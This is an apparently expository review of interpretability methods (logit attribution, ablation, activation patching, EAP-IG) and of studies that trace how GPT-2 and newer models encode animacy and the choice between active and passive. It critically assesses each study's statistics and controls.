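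Part of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. But they accepted that alternative attention patterns exist for some tasks, and that researchers should be careful about treating attention as the only faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that a prediction may have several valid explanations, so the two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest.

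Neither paper tested a transformer, although Kadem and Zheng write in their review that Wiegreffe and Pinter removed attention heads. Attention is probably an even less complete explanation in GPT-2 Small, because the model has many heads instead of one attention layer, the heads read vectors that already mix information from several words, and the residual stream can carry information past any head.

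Dangal and Shakya recently tested whether attention affects predictions in GPT-type models. They raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head at once, which increased average attention to these tokens by 16–24%. This had no clear effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or the smallest LLaMA model. A larger LLaMA model seemed to get worse, and OPT-1.3B improved in some conditions and got worse in others. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing and does not control it. Their evidence is thin in places, because they ran each LLaMA model with only two random seeds and confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, whereas the tests that showed no effect involved longer distances. An average over all heads may also hide a single head whose attention strongly affects a particular prediction.

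The dispute has moved from attention in general to particular heads. Kadem and Zheng treat attention as partial evidence and hold that only an intervention can establish whether an attention pattern affects the output.

### A head's direct push on the output

Direct logit attribution requires no intervention, but it does measure a contribution to the output. Because the logits are a sum with one term for each component, a researcher can read off the term for one head. For animacy, a suitable prompt is "She found the doctor, the one", which could continue with "who" or "which". If *o* is the head's output at the last position, its direct push towards "who" is approximately

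$$
\frac{o\cdot(u_{\text{who}}-u_{\text{which}})}{s}
$$

where the two *u*s are the vectors that the model's final matrix uses to compute the logits of the two words, and *s* is the rescaling factor that the model applied in that run. Taking the difference between two logits removes anything that raises both words equally. A head that handles animacy should push towards "who" after "doctor", and less so or the other way after "box".

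The TransformerLens demo measures how much each head in GPT-2 Small contributes to the correct answer on eight indirect-object prompts. The correct name's logit was on average 3.55 higher than the wrong name's, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely. Head 9.9 alone contributed 2.99 of this difference, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduced it substantially. In Vig and Belinkov's top sentences, head 11.10 attended to the main noun of a phrase, but nothing in those sentences suggests that it would make a correct answer less likely.

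Direct logit attribution misses a head's effects through later components, so an early head that only passes information about animacy to later heads could have a direct contribution to the logits of nearly zero.

### Removing a head

Ablation measures a head's effect on the model's output, including indirect effects through later layers. The researcher removes the head's output, runs the rest of the model as usual, and measures the change in the final logits. The simplest method is to replace the output with zeros. This can damage the model for reasons unrelated to the head's function, because later layers may never have received zeros from it in training. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, classes zero ablation as outside the normal range of activations by construction. Replacing the output with its average over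 many prompts disrupts the model less. For an animacy head, an average over "doctor" and "box" prompts keeps what the outputs have in common and removes the difference between them.

Removing an important head can have little effect because other heads may compensate. In the TransformerLens demo, head 9.9 directly contributed 2.99 to the logit difference, so setting it to zero at the last position should have reduced the difference from 3.55 to 0.57. The difference fell only to 2.92 because other heads changed their behaviour and made up about four fifths of the loss. Head 10.7 favoured the wrong name less strongly, which added about 1 to the difference, and head 10.10 added about 0.8 in favour of the right name. These figures also contradict Kadem and Zheng's description of 9.9 as a head that suppresses correct answers.

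Testing heads one by one takes a separate run for each, which takes a lot of computing time in models with thousands of heads. A common shortcut is to multiply each head's output by a coefficient set to 1 and calculate how steeply the model's loss, or error, changes with the coefficient. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all heads at once. In *Looking for Grammar in all the Right Places*, a write-up of an OpenAI Scholars Program project, Power trained simple classifiers to read parts of speech and grammatical relations from GPT-2's activations. To find out which heads the classifiers depended on, Power compared the shortcut with pruning, which means removing heads. The slopes matched the effects of pruning less closely than Power had hoped, so Power went back to removing each head in turn.

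The write-up gives no figures for the mismatch, but its explanation is sound. The slope measures how the loss changes when a head is weakened slightly, whereas pruning removes the head entirely. Suppose the extra loss is (1 − *c*)², where *c* is the coefficient that scales the head's output. The slope at *c* = 1 is zero, so the shortcut would rank the head as useless, yet reducing *c* to zero raises the loss by 1. The shortcut may still help narrow down a long list of heads, provided that the researcher then tests the remaining ones by removing them.

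### Copying activations between runs

Ablation removes everything a head does on a prompt, including work unrelated to animacy. Activation patching can be more specific. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, saves a head's output from one run, and inserts it into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends this over replacing the output with zeros or averages, because it isolates whatever differs between the two prompts and tends to keep activations closer to their normal range.

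The copying can go in either direction. Suppose the behaviour to explain is the model's preference for "who" after "doctor". Copying a head's output from the "doctor" run into the "box" run tests whether the head is sufficient to restore the preference, which researchers call denoising. Copying from "box" into "doctor" tests whether the head is necessary to maintain it, which they call noising. The numbers in this table are invented:

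| Run | Logit of "who" minus logit of "which" | Share of the 4.0 gap |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor", unchanged | 3.0 | |
| "box", unchanged | −1.0 | |
| "box", with head A's output from "doctor" | 1.0 | 50% restored |
| "doctor", with head A's output from "box" | 2.6 | 10% lost |
| "doctor", with the outputs of heads A and B from "box" | 0.6 | 60% lost |
| "doctor", with head A's output from "nurse" | 2.9 | 2.5% lost |

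Head A alone can restore half of the preference, yet the model loses very little without it. This is probably because head B carries much of the same information, as the preference collapses only when both heads are wrong (fifth row). In the control (last row), swapping one animate noun for another barely changes the preference, so the effect of "box" is not simply due to a change of noun.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to logic gates. If either of two heads is enough (an OR gate), denoising finds both of them, but noising one at a time finds neither. If the model needs both heads (an AND gate), noising finds both, but denoising one at a time finds neither, because the other head is still corrupted. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss real components.

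Denoising can also make a late component look more important than it is. In one toy example, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Patching in the neuron's correct output is enough to restore the prediction, because that output already reflects the information the early head copied. Likewise, a late head that restores "who" may be passing on an animacy distinction that an earlier head made. Path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another, can separate the two heads' contributions. Some methods test all of a model's connections this way.

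Patching finds only components that respond differently to the prompts. With "doctor" and "box", it will miss components that recognise both words as nouns, and it will find some that distinguish the two words in any context. The TransformerLens demo warns that MLP0 nearly always seems important at a position where the token changes, and tentatively suggests that this is because the block works as an extension of the word embeddings in GPT-2 Small. A large patching effect for MLP0 at the noun would therefore be almost no evidence about animacy.

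The unit of measurement also affects the results. If "who" and "which" were the only possible words, the logit differences in the table would correspond to probabilities for "who" of 95% and 27% in the unchanged runs, 73% with head A restored, and 93% with head A replaced. Restoring head A would then close 68% of the gap instead of 50%, and replacing it would lower the result by 3% of the gap instead of 10%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar effect in real experiments on how GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, recalls facts. Patching made the last token of a fact's subject look considerably more important when the researchers measured probabilities than when they measured logit differences.

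Finally, a researcher can patch only a head's attention pattern or only its values. The TransformerLens demo did both for the indirect-object task. For head 9.9 and the other late heads that mattered, the attention pattern accounted for the effect, and patching the values alone did almost nothing. The reverse was true for heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, in the middle of the model. These heads attended to the repeated name in both versions of a prompt but took different information from it.

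## Heads that link animacy to the choice of active or passive in GPT-2

Finding animacy heads requires a behaviour that changes when only the animacy of a noun changes. One such behaviour is the choice between active and passive in English relative clauses. Speakers identifying a person in a picture usually use the passive, as in "the man who's being punched by the woman", and seldom say "the man that the woman is punching". For an object, they are as likely to say "the sandbag that the woman is punching" as "the sandbag that's being punched by the woman". All four phrases are grammatical, and the active and passive versions describe the same event, so animacy affects only how likely speakers are to use each version.

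In 2025, Li and colleagues measured this preference in people and in several language models. In 2026, the same three linguists looked for the attention heads that produce it in GPT-2 Small. The earlier study matters for the later one because a head can only explain an effect that the model has.

### Two explanations for the preference

The man is the subject of the relative clause in "the man who's being punched by the woman", while the woman is the subject in "the man that the woman is punching". Psycholinguists have two main explanations for why speakers prefer to make the man the subject.

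One explanation is that animate nouns come to mind more easily, and speakers tend to make the most accessible noun the subject. "Sandbag" lacks this advantage, so the active is acceptable. The other explanation is that similar concepts, such as "man" and "woman", compete and interfere with each other while the speaker holds both in memory. The passive reduces this interference by delaying "woman" until the end of the clause. "Sandbag" and "woman" are less similar, so the speaker has less reason to delay "woman".

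Both accounts predict more passives for the man than for the sandbag, and most experiments have compared only those two cases. Li and colleagues also varied the animacy of the agent to test between the accounts. The last column gives the share of passives that speakers produced in each condition.

| Modified noun | Agent | Example | Accessibility predicts | Competition predicts | Passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
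| Animate | Animate | A woman lifts a boy | Many passives | Many passives | 96% |
| Inanimate | Animate | A woman lifts a box | Fewer | Fewer | 63% |
| Animate | Inanimate | Balloons lift a boy | Many | Fewer | 95% |
| Inanimate | Inanimate | Balloons lift a box | Fewer | Many | 82% |

### What the speakers did

The percentages come from a small picture experiment. Each of 20 scenes had four versions showing the same action, one for each condition. Five native English speakers each gave 20 responses to questions about the pictures. Another 50 unrelated scenes called for other kinds of sentence.

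The difference between the first two rows was statistically significant. In the fitted model, the odds of a passive were about 15 times as high for a boy lifted by a woman as for a box lifted by a woman. Earlier picture experiments with 16, 30 and 82 speakers found the same contrast, so this part of the result doesn't depend on five people alone.

The third row supports accessibility. A boy and a bunch of balloons are not much alike, so competition should be weak, yet speakers used the passive almost every time. The fourth row is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues suggest that 82% is higher than 63% because two inanimate nouns also compete, so accessibility and competition may both affect the choice. But the 82% did not differ significantly from any of the other rates. With 100 responses spread over four conditions, each percentage comes from about 25 answers. Even if every answer had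 come from a different person, the standard error of the 19-point gap would be about 12 points.

Accessibility might also explain the gap without competition. When a woman lifts a box, she is the more accessible noun, and the active makes her the subject. When balloons lift a box, neither noun is more accessible, so the preference for the active is weaker. The rate of passives should then fall between those in the second and third rows, as it did. Accessibility alone does not explain, however, why two animate nouns produced more passives than two inanimate ones. Li and colleagues mention that an ongoing study with 35 participants replicates their findings, which should make the percentages more reliable.

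### Four models and the same choice

For the language models, Li and colleagues replaced the pictures with short stories. One story has two babies, a mother and a father. The father holds the crying baby, the mother holds the smiling baby, and the question is which baby is crying. The model then scores two answers:

- The baby that is held by the father is crying.
- The baby that the father holds is crying.

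There were 384 such pairs, 96 for each condition. The researchers scored each sentence by its average surprisal per word, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a word. If the passive answer had the lower average, they recorded a choice of the passive.

They tested four models. DistilGPT-2 has 82 million parameters and was trained to imitate the larger GPT-2. GPT-Neo has the same general design as GPT-2 but has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on different text. BERT-base and BERT-large predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so their scores for a word also depend on what follows.

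DistilGPT-2 came closest to the speakers. It favoured passives overall, but chose significantly fewer of them when the modified noun was inanimate and the agent animate, as in the sandbag example. (One sentence in the paper reverses this condition, but the paper's definitions and discussion match the description here.) GPT-Neo, the largest of the four models, was the least like the speakers. It favoured actives, and its passive rate was highest in the condition where the speakers' was lowest. BERT-large chose fewer passives whenever the two nouns differed in animacy, as competition predicts. BERT-base chose the passive so consistently that the effect of animacy fell just short of significance.

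### How far to trust the match

The averaging makes the overall preference for passives hard to interpret. The passive answer about the baby has ten words and the active has eight, and the extra words, "is" and "by", are usually easy to predict. If the passive had a total surprisal of 30 bits and the active 26, the passive would count as the model's choice because its average is lower, at 3.0 bits per word against 3.25. But the active sentence would be 16 times as probable under the model, since each bit is a factor of two. Li and colleagues acknowledge that totals would better reflect the probability of a whole sentence.

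Averaging is less of a problem for comparisons between conditions, since the passive has the same extra words in all of them. Turning each pair into a yes-or-no choice may hide more, because if a model scores the passive far better on every pair, animacy could shift the scores considerably without changing any choice. This may have happened with BERT-base. A researcher studying heads can avoid this loss by measuring how far the preference moves as well as whether it flips.

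The paper's main comparison is a correlation of 0.98 between DistilGPT-2's passive rates and the speakers', which means that the model accounts for 96% of the variance in the speakers' rates. But the correlation uses only four points, one per condition, and each human point is based on a few dozen answers at most. Correlation also ignores the size of an effect. A model with passive rates of 99.6%, 96.3%, 99.5% and 98.2% would correlate perfectly with the speakers, even though animacy hardly affected its choices. BERT-base, whose preference for passives was almost constant, accounted for 88% of the variance in the human rates. The size of the errors is a useful second check. DistilGPT-2's rates were typically off by 14 percentage points and GPT-Neo's by 55.

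Li and colleagues also asked the models directly which answer would sound most natural to a native English speaker. This test added GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two of Google's Gemini models, all recent at the time. GPT-4o-mini matched the speakers most closely, accounting for 96% of the variance, though it chose fewer passives than they did. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the active nearly every time, with the explanation that actives sound more direct. DeepSeek-R1's choices hardly differed between the man and the sandbag.

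DistilGPT-2 did much worse on this version, accounting for only 12% of the variance. It was never trained to follow instructions, so its answers to a question about naturalness may have little to do with the probabilities it assigns to the sentences. The prompt also listed the passive as option 1 and the active as option 2, so a bias toward answering "1" would look like a preference for passives. The surprisal scores are therefore the better guide to the behavior that a search for heads in a GPT-2 model would have to explain.

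### Counting the clauses in web text

A model might match the speakers simply because it has seen the same choices in its training text. To test this, Li and colleagues sampled just over 8,000 sentences from OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web pages that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A parser picked out candidate clauses, and the researchers checked them by hand. Only 1.34% of the sentences contained a relative clause of the right kind. The published percentages work out to 107 clauses:

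| Modified noun | Agent | Active | Passive | Share passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate | Animate | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Inanimate | Animate | 57 | 14 | 20% |
| Animate | Inanimate | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Inanimate | Inanimate | 14 | 15 | 52% |

In this sample, the share of passives depends on the agent and hardly at all on the modified noun. These rates explained only 12% of the variance in the speakers' choices and 26% in DistilGPT-2's, and neither result was significant. Li and colleagues conclude that training data alone cannot explain the model's sensitivity to animacy, which may reflect a deeper generalisation.

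The count is too small to support that. The share for two animate nouns comes from five clauses, and the share for an animate noun with an inanimate agent comes from two. If the single passive in that third row had been an active, the correlation with the speakers' rates would have changed from about 0.33 to about −0.28. Li and colleagues also cite earlier counts in which active clauses were more common with an inanimate modified noun and an animate agent than with two animate nouns (53% versus 25% in the Brown corpus of written English, and 69% versus 9% in the Switchboard corpus of telephone conversations). They accept that such imbalances may contribute to the models' preference for actives when the modified noun is inanimate and the agent is animate.

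In the sample, 71% of these clauses were active, but DistilGPT-2 mostly chose passives, which is evidence against the idea that it copies the overall ratio of actives to passives in such clauses. However, averaging the surprisal may have produced part of the model's preference. A larger count of the same clauses would still leave out most of the relevant evidence in the training text, because main clauses also contain passives and every sentence with a subject provides some information about which nouns tend to be subjects. A model could learn these patterns from the statistics of text, combine them, and generalise to relative clauses it has rarely seen.

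### The heads in GPT-2 Small

The same researchers published *Mechanistic interpretability of Animacy effects on structure choice in GPT-2* in July 2026 in the proceedings of CoNLL, a conference on computational approaches to language. According to a one-sentence account by Punzo and colleagues, the paper investigated how animacy influences the choice between active and passive in GPT-2 Small and identified attention heads that mediate this effect. In that sentence, they do not name the heads, give effect sizes, or say whether the heads change where they attend or what they write.

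A head mediates the effect if some of the noun's influence on the choice passes through it. After "The baby that", the passive continues with "is" and the active with "the". If GPT-2 Small favours different continuations after "The baby that" and "The box that", at least one head must mediate the effect, because only heads carry information from the noun to "that". It would be more informative to find that a few heads mediate most of the effect and that they pass the controls with two nouns of the same category.

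The first word of the continuation is also an imperfect measure of the choice between active and passive. "The baby that is" may continue with the passive "held by the father" or the active "crying", so a head that makes "is" more likely after animate nouns could be helping the model predict either one. Comparing the probabilities of whole clauses avoids this ambiguity but brings back the problem that actives and passives differ in length.

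The two psycholinguistic accounts also imply different mechanisms in the model. If accessibility explains the model's choice, a head could contribute by passing on the animacy of the modified noun alone, whereas competition would require some component to compare the two nouns. In Li and colleagues' stories, both nouns appear before the answer begins, so GPT-2 Small has access to both at "that". A head like 1.5, which attends from a word to others of the same category, could in principle supply information about how similar the two nouns are.

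Activation patching in all four conditions could test this. A researcher could insert a head's output from a prompt about a box into a prompt about a boy. If the head passes on accessibility, the preference for the passive should fall whether a woman or a bunch of balloons does the lifting. If the head reflects competition, the preference should fall when the woman does the lifting, because the patch makes the two nouns seem less alike, and rise when the balloons do, because it makes them seem more alike. An experiment with only the man and the sandbag, both punched by a woman, would give the same result in either case.

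## The animacy circuit in four language models

Whereas Li and colleagues looked for attention heads in one small model, Punzo and colleagues searched four models for any components, and connections between them, that help predict whether the next noun will name a person or a thing. The four were GPT-2 Small and three newer models with three to four billion parameters (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B). In each model they found a set of connections, which they call an animacy circuit, that reproduces most of the behaviour. MLPs matter more than attention heads in these circuits, and the circuits work only partly on new sentences and new answers.

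### Verbs that call for a person or a thing

Each prompt has the form "The [patient] was [verb] by the", where the patient is the noun that undergoes the action. The prompts come in pairs:

- The victim was examined by the
- The victim was blinded by the

The first probably continues with a person, such as "doctor", and the second with a thing, such as "flash". Only the verb changes, so the model has to use the verb's selectional restrictions to predict the upcoming noun. A head that treats "doctor" and "box" differently is responding to a noun already in the text, so the study provides only indirect evidence about such heads.

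GPT-5.4 generated word lists for ten subjects, including buildings, cooking and law. Each list had 20 patients, 10 verbs that suit people, and 10 verbs that suit things. Combining each patient with every possible choice of one verb of each kind gives 2,000 pairs of prompts per subject, or 20,000 in all. Punzo and colleagues checked the lists by hand and then asked Llama 3.3 70B, a larger relative of one of the models under test, whether each prompt made sense. They kept the 16,305 pairs in which both prompts received a "Yes" with a probability above 0.90. They then dropped any pair with a patient or verb longer than one token in any of the four models, which left 9,532.

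These pairs recombine at most 200 verbs, so they provide far fewer than 9,532 independent observations. The two kinds of verb also differ in more than the nouns they take. In the examples the researchers gave GPT-5.4, people inspected bridges and reviewed files, while physical forces flooded the bridges and corrupted the files. A component that distinguished damage from other actions would therefore look much like one that distinguished things from people.

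### Scoring 900 possible answers

No single noun is the right answer to these prompts, so the researchers compared two large sets. For a prompt *x*, the score is

$$
s(x)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\text{logit}(a\mid x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\text{logit}(i\mid x)
$$

where *A* contains 400 to 450 nouns for people, such as "officer" and "farmer", and *I* about as many nouns for objects, substances, events and the like. The nouns came from WordNet, a database that sorts words by meaning. *A* contains no animals, so the test contrasts people with things and leaves out the middle of the animacy scale.

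A model passes a pair if its score is positive after "examined" and negative after "blinded". Llama and GPT-2 Small each passed about 50% of the pairs, Gemma 46% and Qwen 45%. Punzo and colleagues compare these rates with 25%, the rate expected if the two signs were random. A model whose score didn't depend on the verb would pass no pairs, because both prompts would get the same score.

The pass mark may also be too strict. If a model favours nouns for people after any "by the", both scores will be positive, even if "examined" raises the score far more than "blinded" does. GPT-2 Small passed as often as models with more than 20 times its parameters, which suggests the pass rate is a poor measure of how well a model handles the verbs.

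Another problem is that the score averages over so many nouns that it mostly reflects ones the model would never predict. Raising the logit of "storm" alone by 4.5 multiplies its odds by about 90, but changes the average of 450 nouns by only 0.01. Punzo and colleagues also tried averaging only the highest logits in each set, and comparing probabilities instead of logits. They chose the full average because it was stable across models and avoided the very small differences that probabilities produced.

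They then set aside every pair that a model failed. For each model, they searched for a circuit using 500 pairs whose two scores differed by more than 0.5, and tested it on the remaining 3,800 to 4,234. The results therefore explain only how a model gets the contrast right, not what happens in the other half of the pairs. Even among the pairs that all four models passed, the strength of the contrast varied widely. The scores for "The robe was tailored by the" and "The robe was faded by the" differed by 3.4 to 4.5, while those for a program that was "reviewed" or "encrypted" differed by 0.1 or less.

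### Ranking the connections

The search treats a model as a graph whose nodes are the token embeddings, the heads, the MLPs and the final logits. Each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so each term in that sum can be treated as a separate connection, or edge. Path patching can replace what passes along a single edge, but GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and testing each one on hundreds of pairs would take millions of runs.

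Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a faster method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It builds on plain edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching an edge in four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save every component's output.
2. For each edge, subtract the sender's output on the "examined" prompt from its output on the "blinded" prompt.
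3. Calculate the gradient at the receiver, which gives the slope of the loss for each number in the receiver's input. The loss is the score with its sign reversed.
4. Multiply the difference by the gradient entry by entry and add up the results.

The estimate relies on the slope at a single point, so it has the same weakness as the shortcut for ablation. When the extra loss is (1 − *c*)², where *c* scales a head's output, the estimated effect of removing the head is 0 and the true effect is 1. EAP-IG instead averages the slope over several points between the two prompts:

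$$
\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(x'+\frac{k}{m}(x-x')\right)
$$

Here *z*<sub>u</sub> and *z*′<sub>u</sub> are the sender's outputs on the "examined" and "blinded" prompts, *x* and *x*′ are the token embeddings of those prompts, and *m* is the number of points. With five points in the example, *c* takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the slopes are −1.6, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4 and 0, which average −0.8. Removing the head changes *c* by −1, so the estimate is 0.8, much closer to the true value.

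In GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG matched or outperformed the plain method on six tasks. For subject-verb agreement, the plain method's circuits were useless until they contained 1,000 edges. But on the indirect-object task, circuits from both methods stalled at about 60% of the model's performance, whereas circuits from actual patching soon recovered over 80%.

Punzo and colleagues applied EAP-IG to all four models. They merged edges that join the same two components, since one component may feed a head's queries, keys and values separately, and ranked the merged edges by the total size of their scores. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods, recommends treating rankings of this kind as proposals and checking them by intervention.
 
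### How much of the behaviour a circuit restores

The main check is faithfulness. The researchers run the "blinded" prompt, copy in the activations from the "examined" run along the circuit's edges only, and calculate

$$
F=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{blinded}}}{s_{\text{examined}}-s_{\text{blinded}}}
$$

Suppose the full model scores 1.5 after "examined" and −0.5 after "blinded", a difference of 2. If copying the circuit's activations raises the second score to 1.2, the circuit restores 1.7 of that difference, so faithfulness is 1.7 / 2, or 0.85. Faithfulness would be 0 if the circuit restored nothing and 1 if it restored the whole difference.

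Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit overshoots. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) warn that a small gap between the two original scores can inflate faithfulness. With original scores of 0.05 and −0.05, a patched score of 0.15 gives a faithfulness of 2. High faithfulness also does not guarantee the right answer. With original scores of 0.2 and −1.8, a patched score of −0.1 gives a faithfulness of 0.85, but the model still favours things. Punzo and colleagues therefore also report accuracy.

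They tried circuits of increasing size and chose the smallest that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. The last two columns of the table come from pairs not used in the search.

| Model | Edges in circuit | Components involved | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1,342 | 109 of 158 | 0.86 | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 508 of 702 | 0.92 | 98% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 156 of 308 | 0.88 | 97% |
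| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 668 of 1,190 | 0.86 | 98% |

Qwen's circuit uses only 1.74% of the model's edges, compared with 7–13% in the other models. But Qwen has far more edges overall than GPT-2 Small, so its circuit has about nine times as many edges as GPT-2 Small's. All four circuits involve at least half of their model's components, so they are "localised" only in a loose sense.

The same kind of search has found much smaller circuits for other tasks. In GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues needed only 200 to 300 edges to reach the same faithfulness on two number-comparison tasks and one task of naming capitals, while the animacy circuit contains about 3,100 edges before merging. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas report in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* that 28 components account for 89–92% of the attribution in circuits for semantic roles. That percentage is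 a share of estimated scores, not a measure of faithfulness, so the comparison is rough. Punzo and colleagues suggest that predicting animacy requires a larger circuit because it combines the meanings of words with knowledge of which events are plausible and what usually causes them.

Random sets of edges of the same size restored almost nothing, so size alone does not explain the circuits' success. The circuits were also fairly stable. Searches on three samples of 500 pairs gave circuits with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0, where overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them.

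Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. In their tests on three other tasks, overlap between resamples averaged 0.56. Many of their circuits had fewer than 30 edges, so a few changes could reduce the overlap sharply. They also found that changing the method's settings could produce an almost entirely different circuit from the same data. Punzo and colleagues varied the sample but not the settings, and all their samples drew on the same verbs.

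### Removing the top twenty edges

To test whether these edges are also necessary, Punzo and colleagues ran the full model on the "examined" prompt and replaced the activations on the highest-ranked edges with those from the "blinded" prompt. Replacing the top 20 reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06 and accuracy to between 2% and 11%. The models answered much as if the verb had been "blinded", rather than guessing.

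Other sets of 20 edges mattered far less. The researchers removed groups of neighbouring edges from ranks 21 to 200, and 100 random selections from the same range, and faithfulness never fell below 0.58. They also searched for a backup circuit after removing the top 20 edges, but found none with faithfulness above 0.06.

This is strong evidence that the model needs those edges, but weaker evidence that they handle animacy. One of the most important edges runs from the token embeddings to MLP0, and Hanna and colleagues found that this edge is often crucial in unrelated tasks. Only the verb differs between the two prompts, so replacing the edge gives MLP0 the embedding of the wrong verb, which would probably harm any behaviour that depends on the verb. A search for a backup would also fail if the removed edges were the main way the verb's identity enters the model.

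A useful control would compare two verbs that both suit people, such as "examined" and "arrested". If the same 20 edges also controlled which of these verbs the model responded to, most of them would be carrying the verb's identity.

### The first MLP and the later ones

To compare components, Punzo and colleagues added up the scores of all edges entering or leaving each one. MLPs had much higher totals than heads in every model. MLP0 had the highest total in GPT-2 Small by a wide margin and in Llama by a smaller one. It tied for the highest with MLP5 in Gemma and with MLP23 in Qwen.

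Attention still matters despite these totals, because the model makes its prediction at the final "the" and only heads can carry information there from the verb. An MLP in GPT-2 Small also has about 24 times as many parameters as a single head, so comparing the two one to one favours MLPs. It would be fairer to compare each MLP with the summed scores of all the heads in a layer.

MLP0 has a high total but contributes little directly to the difference between the two sets of nouns. The largest direct contributions come mostly from later MLPs. Punzo and colleagues conclude that MLP0 prepares or passes on information about the verb, which later MLPs turn into a preference for people or things. They call this interpretation preliminary because they did not identify the features that the components represent or trace how those features change from layer to layer.

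They also looked at the vectors at the verb before any head or MLP had run. They reduced these vectors to the two directions in which they varied most, and in all four models the verbs that suit people separated clearly from those that suit things. At that stage the vectors reflect only the word and its position, so the separation does not depend on the patient or any other context. It may not depend on animacy either, since the verbs could separate in the same way if the embeddings distinguished verbs of damage from verbs of inspection and repair.

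### Where the important heads attend

The 20 most important edges in each model involve a handful of heads. Punzo and colleagues averaged each head's attention pattern over many prompts, separately for the two kinds of verb:

| Model | Heads | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5.7, 8.7, 8.10, 9.3, 10.11 | Strong attention to the start token |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.4, 2.4, 3.3 | Local attention around the verb and "by" |
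| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.3, 3.18 | From "by" to the verb |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.13 | From the final "the" to "by" |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.5 | Spread over the start token and earlier words |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0 | From "by" to the verb, and more weakly from "the" to both |
| Qwen 3 4B | Mostly heads in layer 0 | From each token to itself or its neighbours |

Llama comes closest to having a clear route from the verb to "the". Heads 1.3 and 3.18 could copy information about the verb to "by", and head 27.13 could then copy it to "the". However, head 27.13 is in the last of Llama's 28 layers, so any MLP in an earlier layer that uses the verb to favour people or things at "the" must receive the information some other way. Gemma's head 3.0 fits the first step of this route, but neither of Gemma's two heads clearly fits the second. Three of Qwen's heads (0.2, 0.5 and 0.15) attend weakly from "by" to the verb.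 A head that attends mainly from a token to itself moves little information between positions, so other heads must carry most of the verb's information to the end of Qwen's prompts.

The five GPT-2 heads that attend to the start token are puzzling. The start token cannot attend to later words, so its vector is the same whichever verb follows. A head that put all its weight there would write the same vector in both prompts, so whatever these five heads contribute must come from the small share of weight they put elsewhere. Head 8.10 also helps GPT-2 Small choose between names in the indirect-object task, so its role is not specific to animacy.

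In all four models, the average attention patterns for the two kinds of verb look almost identical. Punzo and colleagues infer that the heads attend to the same positions for both kinds but pick up different information. That is plausible, but they compared the patterns by eye, and opposite changes on different prompts could cancel out in the average. Patching the attention patterns and the values separately would test the inference.

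### New sentences and new names

Punzo and colleagues also tested whether the circuits still worked when they changed the prompts, the possible answers, or both. The new prompts were 1,000 sentence openings from *BLiMP* (2019), a collection of English minimal pairs for testing grammar. One opening, "Amanda was respected by some", is followed by "waitresses" in the acceptable sentence and "picture" in the unacceptable one. The new answers were about 100 names of people and 100 names of places, organisations, products and works. For these names, the prompts ended at "by".

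The table gives the accuracy of each circuit, with that of the full model in parentheses.

| Model | New prompts | New answers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

On new prompts, the circuits of GPT-2 Small and Llama slightly outperformed the full models. Punzo and colleagues describe Qwen's circuit as the only one that did not transfer well, but Gemma's also did much worse than the full model. They suggest that Qwen's circuit may be more sensitive to new data because it is so much smaller than the others. But it is smaller only as a share of its model's edges, and it contains more edges than the circuits of GPT-2 Small and Gemma.

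The accuracy figures for BLiMP prompts are hard to interpret because every prompt requires an animate noun. A circuit that always favoured people would score 100%, and one that always favoured things would score 0%. The 95% and 5% for GPT-2 Small's circuit may therefore reflect an overall bias towards people or things that reversed when names replaced common nouns. A fair test would also need prompts where the correct answer is an inanimate noun.

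The BLiMP openings have no contrasting prompts, which also creates a problem for running the circuit alone. Researchers must fill the rest of the model with activations from such a prompt, and Punzo and colleagues do not explain what they used instead. They report faithfulness for both BLiMP tests, but Kisako and colleagues define faithfulness on a new task using scores for that task's own contrasting prompts. The reported values are also identical, in all four models, to those from the original task. They were probably carried over by mistake, so accuracy is the only usable measure for these tests.

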